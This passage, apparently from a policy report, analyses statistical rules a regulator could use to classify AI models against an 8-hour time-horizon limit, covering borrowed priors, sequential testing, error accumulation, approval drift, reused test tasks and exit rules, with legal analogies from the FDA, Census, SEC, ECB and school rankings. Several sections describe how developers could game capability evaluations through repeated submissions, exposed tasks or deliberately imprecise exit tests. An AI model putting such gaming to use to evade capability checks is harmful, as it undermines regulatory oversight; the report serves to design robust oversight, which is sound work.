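Earlier evidence is less comparable to the new case in AI than in these drug trials. Rebyota was the same product in both trials, and a children's trial usually tests a drug that adults already take, so the old and new cases differ mainly in the patients or the disease. A new AI model is a new product, which its developer has usually tried to make more capable than the last. FDA's procedures therefore carry over to AI better than the amount of borrowing FDA has accepted for particular drugs.

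### Pooled estimates that decide a legal or financial status

Some US agencies use pooled estimates to apply fixed legal thresholds. Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires certain counties and other local jurisdictions to provide election materials in a minority language. A jurisdiction can qualify if more than 10,000 of its voting-age citizens, or more than 5% of them, belong to a single language minority and have limited English, and if that group's illiteracy rate is above the national rate. In December 2021 the Census Bureau listed 331 jurisdictions that met the criteria.

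The Bureau's survey reaches few people in many of these places, so since 2011 it has combined each jurisdiction's own responses with predictions from a statistical model fitted to many jurisdictions. The fewer the local responses, the more the final estimate depends on the model. This estimate determines whether the law applies, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the Bureau's determinations.

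This is the closest legal parallel to borrowing from earlier models' results to apply a time-horizon limit, because both compare a noisy measurement with a fixed number. The Bureau has two advantages. It can use data from thousands of jurisdictions to estimate how much they vary, whereas an AI regulator might have only five earlier versions. It also surveys all the jurisdictions over the same period, so, unlike an AI regulator, it does not have to predict growth from one case to the next.

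Section 203 compares the estimate with the threshold and does not require the whole interval to lie on one side. A regulator who did the same in the invented case would clear any model with an estimate below 8 hours. Without a prior, the model would have to measure under 8 hours, but with the full prior the regulator would clear it at measurements up to 16.5 hours. With that prior, the regulator would clear a model with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours 98% of the time. Pooling is much less harmful in a large survey with a well-estimated spread than it would be with a few AI models and a prediction that might be too low.

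Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses a hierarchical model to help set financial penalties. Its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program can cut a hospital's payments by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days. For patient *i* with characteristics *x<sub>ij</sub>* at hospital *j*, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha_j+\beta^\top x_{ij},\qquad \alpha_j\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

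A hospital's effect, *α<sub>j</sub>*, describes how its patients fare after allowing for how ill they were. Medicare divides the number of readmissions predicted with the hospital's own effect by the number expected with the average effect, *μ*. A ratio above one means more readmissions than an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Since the 2019 financial year, Medicare has compared each hospital's ratio with the median for hospitals that serve a similar share of low-income patients.

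The common distribution pulls the estimates for small hospitals furthest towards the average. Suppose the national readmission rate is 20% and hospital effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 in log-odds. The estimate for a hospital with 1,000 patients would keep about 78% of its measured difference from the average, but the estimate for one with 25 patients would keep only about 8%, so the formula could almost completely hide a small hospital's poor record.

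Silber and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, showed that this was a practical problem. Using data on about 208,000 patients, they studied a similar model that Medicare used to publish hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals that treated few heart attack patients tended to have higher death rates, but the model pulled their estimates towards the national average, which made these hospitals look better than they were. Adding each hospital's number of patients to the model improved its predictions.

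A group of statisticians led by Arlene Ash replied in a 2012 white paper for Medicare, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*. They defended hierarchical models because the raw rates of small hospitals vary too much by chance to be reliable. But Medicare could pull a small hospital's estimate towards the average for similar hospitals instead of a single national average, while leaving the characteristics that make them similar out of the "expected" figure so that they did not excuse poor care.

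Silber's objection applies equally to a model trained with a new method, because a prior centred on ordinary successors would partly hide its improvement. A regulator could follow Ash and colleagues and centre the prior on earlier models trained in the same way, but the first model to use a new method has no such predecessors.

### Carried-over test results and filled gaps

US vehicle-emissions rules let a carmaker certify a new model year by reusing whole test results from a similar vehicle that it has already certified, if it can show that those results represent emissions equivalent to or worse than the new model's. Carmakers must also test some vehicles after customers have driven them, which gives the Environmental Protection Agency a later check on the original data.

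As with the EU code's reference model, the old result can stand in for a new one because the old case was at least as bad. An AI developer could reasonably carry over a test result if it changed only a model's price or user interface. In the invented case, it could not carry over the predecessor's 2-hour time horizon, because the new model is expected to be more capable and its measured time horizon is three times as long.

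In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered how the Census Bureau had filled gaps in the 2000 census. When the Bureau could not establish whether an address was occupied or how many people lived there, it used information from a nearby household of a similar type. This added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4%, to the national count and gave North Carolina a seat in Congress that would otherwise have gone to Utah.

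Utah argued that the method was a form of sampling, which federal law forbids for dividing seats among the states, and that it violated the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration". The Court rejected both arguments, though Justice O'Connor would have accepted the first and Justices Thomas and Kennedy the second. The majority distinguished choosing a sample to represent the population from trying to count everyone and then filling the remaining gaps.

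The majority also stressed how limited the method was. The Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, the inferences concerned a tiny share of the population, manipulation was unlikely, and leaving the gaps empty would have made the count less accurate. The decision interprets census law and would not by itself authorise a prior for AI models, but it suggests what a court might ask about one. A regulator in the invented case could say that it had tested the model first, but not that it had borrowed little from earlier models, since the full prior supplies 51% of the precision in the final estimate.

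## How should testing proceed in stages and across releases?

The most direct way to narrow the interval is to run more tasks. A regulator could add them in batches and stop once it seemed clear whether the model exceeded the limit, which would save effort on models far from it. But stopping this way raises the error rate unless the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

Suppose a model's true horizon is exactly 8 hours and the regulator computes a new 95% interval after each of five equal batches of tasks. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing 8 hours, but the chance that at least one of the five misses is about 14%. Half of those misses put the whole interval below the limit, so the false clearance rate rises from 2.5% to about 7%. The regulator stops testing once an interval falls entirely below the limit, so it never runs the later tasks that might have corrected the error.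 Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses* that a wrong rejection eventually becomes certain if interim analyses continue indefinitely.

### Wald's test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that allows a decision after every observation, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses by how well each predicts the results so far. For a limit of 8 hours, the regulator could use eight-hour tasks. A model at the limit succeeds on 50% of them. The other hypothesis might be 30%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 3 hours if the slope is 0.6 per doubling. After *n* tasks, the ratio is

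$$R_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid 50\%)}{P(x_i\mid 30\%)},$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the result on task *i*. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. With a 5% error rate each way, the test puts the model in the stricter class when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Six straight successes bring the ratio to 21, and nine straight failures bring it to 1/21, so either run ends the test.

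The test takes longer when results are mixed. If one of the two hypotheses is true, it needs roughly 30 to 35 tasks on average, compared with about 62 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with those error rates needs fewer tasks on average under either hypothesis. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to AI agents. Checking that an agent still passes 90% of its trials, rather than 80%, takes about 109 trials with a fixed-size test. Wald's test takes about 52 if the agent still passes 90%.

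The method helps least in borderline cases. A model with a 6-hour horizon solves 44% of eight-hour tasks, a rate between the two hypotheses. Wald's test would take about 50 tasks on average and put the model in the stricter class about three times in four. METR's early 2026 suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the regulator would often run out of tasks before reaching a decision. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this problem kept the test out of most clinical trials. When the truth lies between the hypotheses, the test has no maximum length, but it does eventually end, contrary to the paper's claim that it must continue forever.

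### Counting tasks instead of runs

Wald's calculation assumes independent results, but repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. METR launches six runs on each task. If a regulator entered these runs into the test one by one, a single task that the model always passes would produce six straight successes and end the test. Two tasks that the model always fails would be enough to clear it. If the model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, a model exactly at the limit would be falsely cleared about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

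Each task should therefore contribute one result, such as the outcome of a run chosen in advance. Tasks from the same family share some of their difficulty, so drawing only one task per family would be safer still. The task order also has to be random, because a test that opened with unusually hard tasks could reach nine failures before it included a typical task.

Reducing repeat runs is a better way to save computing time. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that stops testing once a credible interval is narrow enough, whatever the score. This biases the result much less than stopping when a model looks weak. In nine settings with about 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, the method skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model's success rate is below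 1%, the method treats the interval as five times wider to avoid stopping just before a rare success.

### Planned looks

Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks in advance and make each look stricter than a single test would be, so that the overall error rate stays at the chosen level. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same standard at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design is very strict at first and close to the ordinary single-test standard at the end. The table gives the measured horizon below which a model would clear under each design in the invented case, with five equal batches and an error of 0.51 doublings once all the tasks are done.

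| Share of tasks done | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 h | 1.2 h | 13 min |
| 40% | 2.7 h | 2.1 h | 1.3 h |
| 60% | 3.3 h | 2.7 h | 2.4 h |
| 80% | 3.7 h | 3.1 h | 3.2 h |
| 100% | 4 h | 3.4 h | 3.9 h |
| False clearance at a true 8 h | 7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's version adds little to the sample size if the test runs to the end. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a trial of when to start kidney treatment in intensive care, with three planned looks at the data at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The looks raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560. This version also suits a clearance decision because it makes clearance nearly impossible early on, when a few unusual tasks could dominate the result.

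Interim looks need no such correction if they can end the test early only by placing the model in the stricter class. Ryan and colleagues simulated a trial of a lung treatment with up to 50 looks. Stopping early to declare success raised the false-positive rate above its 2.5% target. Stopping early because the treatment looked unpromising generally lowered that rate, but it also made an effective treatment less likely to succeed. A regulator could likewise stop testing an obviously capable model at any time without making false clearance more likely.

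In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues applied Pocock's method to 206 models that interpret images and text. In one experiment, they dropped models as soon as their scores were clearly below 60 points and tested the rest until their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full benchmark on average, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold. The savings were much smaller in close cases, and separating two models that differed by under 1.2 points typically took the whole dataset. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, reaches the same conclusion about close comparisons.

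### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

A regulator may not know in advance how many looks it will take. Confidence sequences, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, allow for this. They consist of one interval *C<sub>n</sub>* after each task, with

$$P(\theta\in C_n\ \text{for every } n)\ge 95\%,$$

where *θ* is the true value. An ordinary 95% interval makes this promise for one sample size at a time. Because the new promise covers all of them together, the regulator can stop for any reason, including that the latest interval lies below the limit.

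Imaginary bets are one way to construct such a sequence. For each possible success rate, the analyst starts with $1 and bets against that rate on every task, at odds that would be fair if the rate were true. Fair odds give at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the analyst removes the rate from the interval once the money reaches $20.

To rule out a success rate of 50% on eight-hour tasks, the analyst could bet as if the true rate were 30%. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.4, and each success multiplies it by 0.6. Nine straight failures turn $1 into $20.66, so the model clears, as it does under Wald's test. For a false clearance rate of 2.5%, the money would have to reach $40, which takes eleven straight failures. The intervals are wider than an ordinary interval from the same tasks because they let the analyst stop at any time.

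Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, and choose the bets from those predictions. They update the predictions as the new model's answers come in. Wrong predictions make the interval narrow more slowly but don't affect its coverage. In their simulations, this slowdown occurred when the new model differed most from the earlier ones. They also tried using the predictions to select the next question, but picking questions at random often did about as well.

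Their guarantee covers the average success rate on a fixed set of questions, but a horizon refers to a wider population of tasks. A confidence sequence for the existing long tasks would therefore leave out the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

### May a prior shorten the test?

The full prior from the invented case would clear the new model before its first task, so there would be no staged test to shorten. With weaker priors, checking the results repeatedly can raise the chance of falsely clearing a model. The posterior does not account for this, because it depends only on the data and the prior, not on why testing stopped. If models' true horizons follow the prior, at most 2.5% of the models cleared at 97.5% certainty are at or above the limit, however often the regulator checks. But this does not limit the chance of false clearance for any particular model.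 With the half-weight prior, a model whose true horizon is 8 hours has an 8% chance of being falsely cleared if the regulator checks only the full results, and about a 20% chance if it checks five times.

Even the average guarantee depends on the prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports simulations in which it failed when the true effects came from a different distribution than the analysis assumed. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the prior must not depend on when the test stops. A regulator that adjusted its prior after an unwelcome interim result would violate that condition.

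Statisticians disagree about whether this matters. Ryan and colleagues suggest that trials might move away from controlling false positives altogether. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that the high error rate would still exist but would no longer appear in the reported result. Regulators have generally sided with this objection for late-stage trials, although the FDA now accepts that the usual limit on false positives may be unsuitable when a trial borrows information.

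One compromise is to keep the Bayesian rule but tighten its thresholds. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes designs that set the required posterior probability at each analysis to limit the overall rate of false positives. Alternatively, the regulator could use the prior only to plan the test. FDA's draft guidance mentions Bayesian calculations as a way to decide when to do interim analyses.

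The regulator can shorten the test by using the prior to set the bets. A 4-hour prediction implies a success rate of about 35% on eight-hour tasks. If the prediction is right, bets based on that rate turn $1 into $20 after about 70 tasks, compared with about 80 for bets based on 30%. If the prediction is far too low, say 1 hour, a model with a 4-hour horizon will probably never clear, because each success costs the gambler too much. Even with a bad prior, a model at the limit has at most a 5% chance of clearing, so the test becomes longer but no less safe. Even the 70-task test needs more long tasks than METR has had.

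### Errors across many releases

Even if a regulator limits the error rate of each test, the chance of at least one error grows as more models are released. If it tests 20 models whose true horizons are all exactly 8 hours, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of being falsely cleared, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%.

If the tests share tasks, the chance of at least one false clearance falls, but the errors cluster. With a correlation of 0.8 between the measurement errors, that chance is about 11%. The expected number of false clearances is still 0.5, so when any occur, the regulator wrongly clears four or five models on average.

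The regulator could hold the overall chance of false clearance to 2.5% by dividing that error rate among the releases (a Bonferroni correction). Each model would then have a 0.125% chance of false clearance at the limit. To clear, a model would need a measured horizon under 2.7 hours instead of 4, and a model with a true horizon of 4 hours would clear only 14% of the time, compared with 50% before. The regulator would also have to decide whose releases to count, and for how long. If the count never ends, the permitted error rate per model shrinks towards zero and eventually almost no model clears.

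For separate models, this seems too great a burden. Two falsely cleared models do roughly twice the harm of one, so it is better to limit the expected number of false clearances than the chance of at least one, and the error rate per model already does this. That rate isn't enough if a developer can submit near-copies of the same model until one passes. Twenty attempts on fresh tasks would give a model whose time horizon is exactly at the limit a 40% chance of passing at least once. A regulator should therefore make all versions of one model share a single error allowance, or combine their results into one continuing test.

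### Drift through small approvals

Errors can also accumulate because each approval changes the standard for the next. In drug regulation this is called bio-creep. A new drug may only need to be "not much worse" than the current one, so a series of small losses can add up to a large one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

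They simulated a developer who proposed a new version at each time step. Versions were judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An acceptable update had to improve at least one of these and lose no more than 5 percentage points on the other. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- "Fixed" kept the original version.
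- "Blind" approved everything.
- "Baseline" tested each update against the original.
- "Reset" tested each update against the last approved version.
- "BAC" tested each update against every approved version and limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps.
- "BABR" worked similarly but allowed more approvals after proven improvements.

In the first simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two alternating. In the second, versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Each simulation ran 50 times.

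| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When performance declined steadily, "Reset" approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity and a similar amount of specificity, because each update looked acceptable compared with the one before. "Baseline" avoided this, but in the second simulation it kept accepting versions that were better than the original and worse than their immediate predecessors. Comparing each update with all approved versions worked well in both simulations, though it slowed approvals when every update was a large improvement.

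The protection also depends on stable conditions. When the versions' relative merits kept changing, BAC ended at 63% sensitivity, while the original version would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) was written to address this weakness. Changing the task suite could cause a similar problem for AI models.

A legal limit in hours prevents the simplest kind of drift because it stays fixed across releases. If a rule instead allowed any model whose time horizon was within half a doubling of the previous model's, four releases could raise the horizon from 2 hours to 8. The EU's code of practice largely prevents such a chain by restricting which models can serve as references.

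Borrowing can bring the drift back in another form. Suppose the regulator uses each model's final estimate to predict the next, expects one doubling per release, and gives each new test a weight of 0.49. If horizons actually grow by 1.9 doublings per release, as the rate measured in November 2026 implies for seven-month gaps, the first estimate is 0.46 doublings too low. The next estimate inherits part of that error and adds to it. The estimates eventually settle 0.94 doublings below the truth, at about half the true horizon. If the regulator instead predicts from the predecessor's own test result, the shortfall stays at 0.46 doublings.

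### When did the line cross the limit?

Testing releases one at a time also ignores evidence from the other releases. Several results just below the limit may together suggest that a developer's models have crossed it, even if no single test shows this. Change detection methods estimate whether and when a series of measurements shifted from one level to another.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift. Suppose the regulator wants to detect a move from 4 hours to 8. On the log2 scale these are 2 and 3, with a midpoint of 2.5, or 5.7 hours. For a measured horizon *y<sub>k</sub>* on that scale, the total after release *k* is

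$$C_k=\max(0,\ C_{k-1}+y_k-2.5).$$

The regulator raises an alarm when the total reaches 1. Suppose four successive releases have measured time horizons of 5, 6, 7 and 9 hours. The totals after each release are 0, 0.08, 0.39 and 1.06, so the fourth release triggers the alarm. The interval from the fourth release alone would run from 4.5 to 18 hours and would be inconclusive by itself.

Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long record of weak models cannot offset later strong ones, as it could in a prior built from earlier versions. If the errors are independent and the level stays at 4 hours, false alarms are at least 47 releases apart on average. But after a jump to 8 hours, each release adds only half a doubling to the total on average, so the alarm usually takes two or three releases. With seven months between releases, that is more than a year.

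Albert Shiryaev's method, from the early 1960s, adds a prior probability *ρ* that the change happens at any given release. Let *O<sub>k</sub>* be the odds that it has already happened, and *L<sub>k</sub>* the likelihood of the latest measurement at the new level divided by its likelihood at the old one. Then

$$O_k=\frac{O_{k-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\,L_k .$$

If *ρ* is 20%, the probability that the line has crossed rises from 11% to 36%, 76% and then 98% over the same four measurements. This answers the regulator's question more directly than CUSUM does, but a poor choice of *ρ* would trigger the alarm too early or too late. Both methods assume a sudden jump between two levels. A regulator would do better to monitor a line that normally improves by tracking the gap between each result and the predicted trend, or by using a version designed for gradual change.

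Developers may also alter a model between official releases. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that a regulator could use to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since certification. The test requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, and it detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. A detected change doesn't show that the model is more capable, but it would be a reason to measure the time horizon again.

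### Using the same tasks again

All these methods become less reliable if developers see the result of each attempt, because they can then keep whichever changes happened to raise the score, or to lower it if they want to stay below a limit.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the FDA, measured how serious this can be in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They simulated a developer who already had the best possible model and proposed 50 harmful changes, each tested on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change was approved. Testing every change at an unadjusted 10% error rate led to the approval of at least one harmful change in 75% of simulations. By the end, accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

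Corrected procedures kept the chance of approving any bad change to 10%. Each approval or rejection can lead to a different next proposal, so these procedures represent the developer's possible choices as a branching tree and divide the 10% error allowance among the branches. When the proposed changes were mostly good, a plain Bonferroni correction approved only 2 of up to 15 on average. The best new method approved 5.5 by passing on unused allowance after each approval and accounting for the similarity between successive versions.

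The guarantee requires the regulator to reveal nothing except the class. A developer learns far more from a published horizon, with its interval and a list of failed tasks, than from one yes or no. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and it adjusts the software around each model on a small, separate set of tasks before running the main test. When it tests open-weight models, it uses only hosting companies that agree to retain no data. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped sharply when METR left out the public tasks, which suggests that exposed tasks may substantially inflate a model's measured horizon.

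Keeping the tasks secret does not remove the errors that reusing one suite introduces into every model's results, so the regulator would also need some new tasks for each round. It could keep part of the old set to compare releases and replace the rest. Staged testing makes this easier because, if a weak model fails its first nine long tasks, the regulator can save the remaining unseen tasks for a model closer to the limit.

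## How can a classification be kept from flipping between releases?

If a developer's models stopped improving, every new version might have a true horizon of exactly 8 hours, right at the limit. A regulator that classified each version by its point estimate would be equally likely to place it above or below the limit. Consecutive versions would get different classes half the time if their errors were independent, and about 20% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Even models with a true horizon of 6 hours would change class at a third of releases if errors were independent.

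Clearing a model only when its whole interval lies below 8 hours moves the flipping to shorter horizons. A model line whose horizon stays at 8 hours would then change class at about 5% of its releases, but one that stays at 4 hours would change at half of them.

These changes are costly. A developer might hire staff and commission evaluations for the stricter class, then find one release later that it no longer needs them. Customers could face new conditions of use after a routine update. The public is at risk when a line at the limit drops into the laxer class by chance, because the developer may remove safeguards although the models are just as capable. Regulators have extra work too. When a euro-area bank moves between supervisors, the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* requires the outgoing one to report on the bank's history and risks, and to try to finish pending procedures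 first. (The ECB is the European Central Bank.)

A regulator can reduce the number of changes with hysteresis, a rule that requires stronger or longer evidence to leave a class than to enter it. The regulator can set the exit cutoff below the entry cutoff or wait for several low results. The table compares some exit rules for a line already in the stricter class, assuming independent errors of 0.51 doublings and re-entry whenever a version measures 8 hours or more.

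| Evidence needed to leave | Chance of meeting it at a true 8 h | Releases that change class at a true 8 h | Average tests before leaving at a true 6 h | Average tests before leaving at a true 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result below 8 h | 50% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| One result below 6.4 h | 26% | 35% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| One result below 4 h | 2.5% | 5% | 8 | 2 |
| Three results in a row below 8 h | 12.5% | 12.5% | 4.9 | 3.2 |
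| Two results in a row below 6.4 h | 7% | 10% | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The chances in the second column are for a single test, or for one run of two or three tests, so the chance of at least one error grows with more releases. Over ten releases, a model line at 8 hours has a 95% chance of wrongly leaving the stricter class at least once under the 6.4-hour cutoff, 51% under the three-result rule and 22% under the 4-hour cutoff. The 4-hour cutoff is the safest, but it keeps a line at 6 hours in the stricter class for about eight releases, even though all those models are below the limit. In every column, requiring two results below 6.4 hours does slightly better than requiring three below 8 hours.

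Waiting for several results helps much less if all the tests use the same tasks, because their errors are then correlated. If the line is at the 8-hour limit, three results in a row fall below the limit 12.5% of the time when errors are independent, but 35% of the time when the correlation between them is 0.8. The correlation doesn't affect the error rate of a single cutoff, so a waiting period is another reason to use new tasks for each round.

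Hysteresis is a crude form of borrowing, because a predecessor's class affects the new model's. In the invented case, the predecessor measured 2 hours and would have been in the laxer class. If models enter the stricter class only at 8 hours or more, the new model, at 6 hours, would also be in the laxer class. If the predecessor had been in the stricter class, and models left that class only below 4 hours, the same 6-hour measurement would have placed the new model in the stricter class.

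An entry cutoff of 8 hours also misses half of the models exactly at the limit. A regulator more concerned about wrongly clearing models could lower both cutoffs, so that models enter the stricter class at a measured 4 hours and leave it below 2.8. The new model would then be in the stricter class, and a series of models at 4 hours would change class at about a quarter of its releases instead of half.

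### Exit rules in existing law

The 6.4-hour cutoff copies a ratio from US securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets companies' reporting duties partly by their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A company becomes a "large accelerated filer", the category with the shortest reporting deadlines, at $700 million, but loses that status only when its float falls below $560 million. Companies enter the next category down at $75 million and leave it below $60 million. Both exit values are 80% of the entry values. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains that the lower exit values were meant to keep "small fluctuations in public float" from causing frequent changes in status, which could confuse companies and investors.

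The same 20% gap is too small for time horizons. A company can calculate its public float almost exactly, so the gap only has to allow for movements in its share price. A gap between time-horizon cutoffs also has to allow for measurement error, and 20% is only 0.32 doublings, well under one standard deviation of the invented measurement.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a different approach, partly because it thought the separate exit values had made the rules too complicated. A company would change status only after its float had been above or below a single $2 billion threshold for two years running. In the proposal's example, a company with floats of $1.9 billion, $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion in successive years never enters the stricter category. If the third figure were $2.5 billion, it would enter, and it would stay there even if its float fell to $1.9 billion the next year. The SEC acknowledges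 that a company that shrinks may have to provide full disclosure for another year, and that investors in a company that grows may have to wait a year for full disclosure.

The EU uses a similar two-way delay when classifying small and medium-sized businesses. Under the European Commission's 2003 recommendation, a company gains or loses that status only after falling below or exceeding the size ceilings for two consecutive accounting periods.

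For AI models, delaying entry into the stricter class would be dangerous. If horizons double every 3.6 months and releases are seven months apart, the second model above the limit would have nearly four times the horizon of the first. If entry required two results above the limit, the first model would have stayed in the laxer class for those seven months.

Euro-area bank supervision delays only a bank's exit from a classification. The ECB directly supervises banks it classifies as "significant", for example because their assets exceed €30 billion. It can classify a bank as significant after one annual review. If it did so because of the bank's size, economic importance or cross-border business, the bank loses that status only after three consecutive calendar years in which it met none of those criteria. The rule on leaving does not include a reason for choosing three years. The ECB can decide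 without waiting after a merger, the sale of a large division or another exceptional change.

The ECB (2017) applied this asymmetry in that year's review, when it added one bank because of its growth and removed two after the three-year waiting period. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) listed 112 significant institutions, with none added or removed for January 2026. That stability may be due as much to banks changing size slowly as to the waiting period.

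The ECB's *Assessing the significance of banks* (2018) explains that the ECB may also take over supervision of a bank before it reaches the size threshold, if the bank will probably far exceed that threshold soon. That year, the ECB classified Barclays Bank Ireland as significant because the bank was expected to expand after Brexit.

The EU's Digital Services Act also applies a waiting period only to leaving a category. According to the European Commission, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as very large, and then has four months to comply with extra duties. The designation ends once the platform has been below 45 million for a full year. The law specifies "an uninterrupted period of one year", as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, so the year starts again if the platform returns to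 45 million.

Banks and platforms have to report new figures regularly, so waiting periods measured in years work for them. An AI developer could go a year without releasing a model, which would leave the regulator with no new test results. A waiting period for a model line should therefore be measured in test results instead of months.

### Noise in school rankings

American states faced the same problem when they began rewarding and penalising schools for their test scores. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, showed how unreliable one year's results were. For a school with 69 pupils per grade, the median for elementary schools, the 95% interval for its average fourth-grade score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

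They also estimated how much of each year's change was temporary. If a school's true performance never changed, a lucky year would produce a rise followed by a fall, and the correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5. If all changes were permanent, the correlation would be zero. The correlation was −0.37 for North Carolina's fourth-grade maths scores, so about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

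Time horizons could be nearly as noisy. With a between-version spread *τ* of 0.5 doublings and independent measurement errors *s* of 0.51, the share of the variance in measured steps that comes from error is

$$\frac{2s^2}{2s^2+\tau^2}=\frac{0.52}{0.77}=68\%.$$

Any rule that requires an unbroken run of good results can fail because of noise. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 would have penalised schools that did not improve every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, progress that other states envied. Yet Kane and Staiger found that only 11% of the state's schools had improved in maths in all five years, and fewer than 2% had done so in both maths and reading, so the rule would have penalised almost all of them. Congress rewrote the rule after an early analysis revealed the problem.

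An exit rule that requires three low results in a row has the same weakness. A line at 6 hours has a 21% chance of measuring above the limit on each test, and every such result restarts the count. The regulator could instead accept any three low results out of four. This would raise the chance that a line at 6 hours exits within four tests from 60% to 81%, but also raise the chance for a line at 8 hours from 19% to 31%.

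Less precise measurements also produce more extreme results. The smallest tenth of North Carolina's elementary schools were 23 times as likely as the largest tenth to rank among the state's 25 most improved, although average gains did not differ significantly by size. For the same reason, a developer trying to leave the stricter class would prefer a small test. If the measurement error were 1 doubling instead of 0.51, a system with a true time horizon of 8 hours would measure under 4 hours 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. The regulator should set a minimum precision for exit tests, or lower the cutoff when the test is less precise.

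Kane and Staiger recommended pooling several years of results, and No Child Left Behind as enacted allowed states to use three-year averages. Kane and Staiger's best weighted average gives past years more weight when a single year is unreliable and when true performance persists, much like the shrinkage formulas for time horizons. They had already used this approach in *Improving School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2001). It more than doubled the *R*² of forecasts one or two years ahead, compared with using a single year's score. Simple averages usually achieved over half of that gain.

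Pooling works well for schools because they change slowly. The lasting part of a school's average score had a correlation of about 0.9 from one year to the next. AI model lines usually improve, so a plain average of past horizons would underestimate the newest model's horizon unless the regulator forecast the growth and added it.

### Smoothing the estimate and delaying the label

Pooling smooths the estimate, while a waiting period delays the change of class without changing the estimate. The SEC proposal does both, averaging a company's share price over ten trading days and then waiting for a second year before changing the company's status. The two steps barely overlap, because ten days of prices carry over almost nothing from the year before. But when a regulator smooths horizons across releases and also waits for several releases, both steps depend on the same earlier results, and each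 slows the response to a real change.

Suppose the last model in a line had a measured time horizon of 2 hours. The regulator expects one doubling per release and gives each new test a weight of 0.49, as in the invented case. A new training method then produces three versions with measured horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours. The smoothed estimate is 7.9 hours for the first, just below the limit, and 22 hours for the second. If the regulator also waits for two estimates in a row above the limit, the line enters the stricter class with the third model, whereas it would have entered with the first without smoothing or delay.

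A developer can be held in the wrong class as well. Suppose a line with a smoothed estimate of 16 hours switches to cheaper models that each measure 3 hours, and that the regulator expects no growth. A model can leave when its whole interval lies below 8 hours:

| Rule | The line leaves with |
|---|---|
| Each model's own test | the first cheaper model |
| Smoothing | the second |
| Three results in a row | the third |
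| Smoothing and three results in a row | the fourth |

With seven months between releases, the fourth model arrives 21 months after the first.

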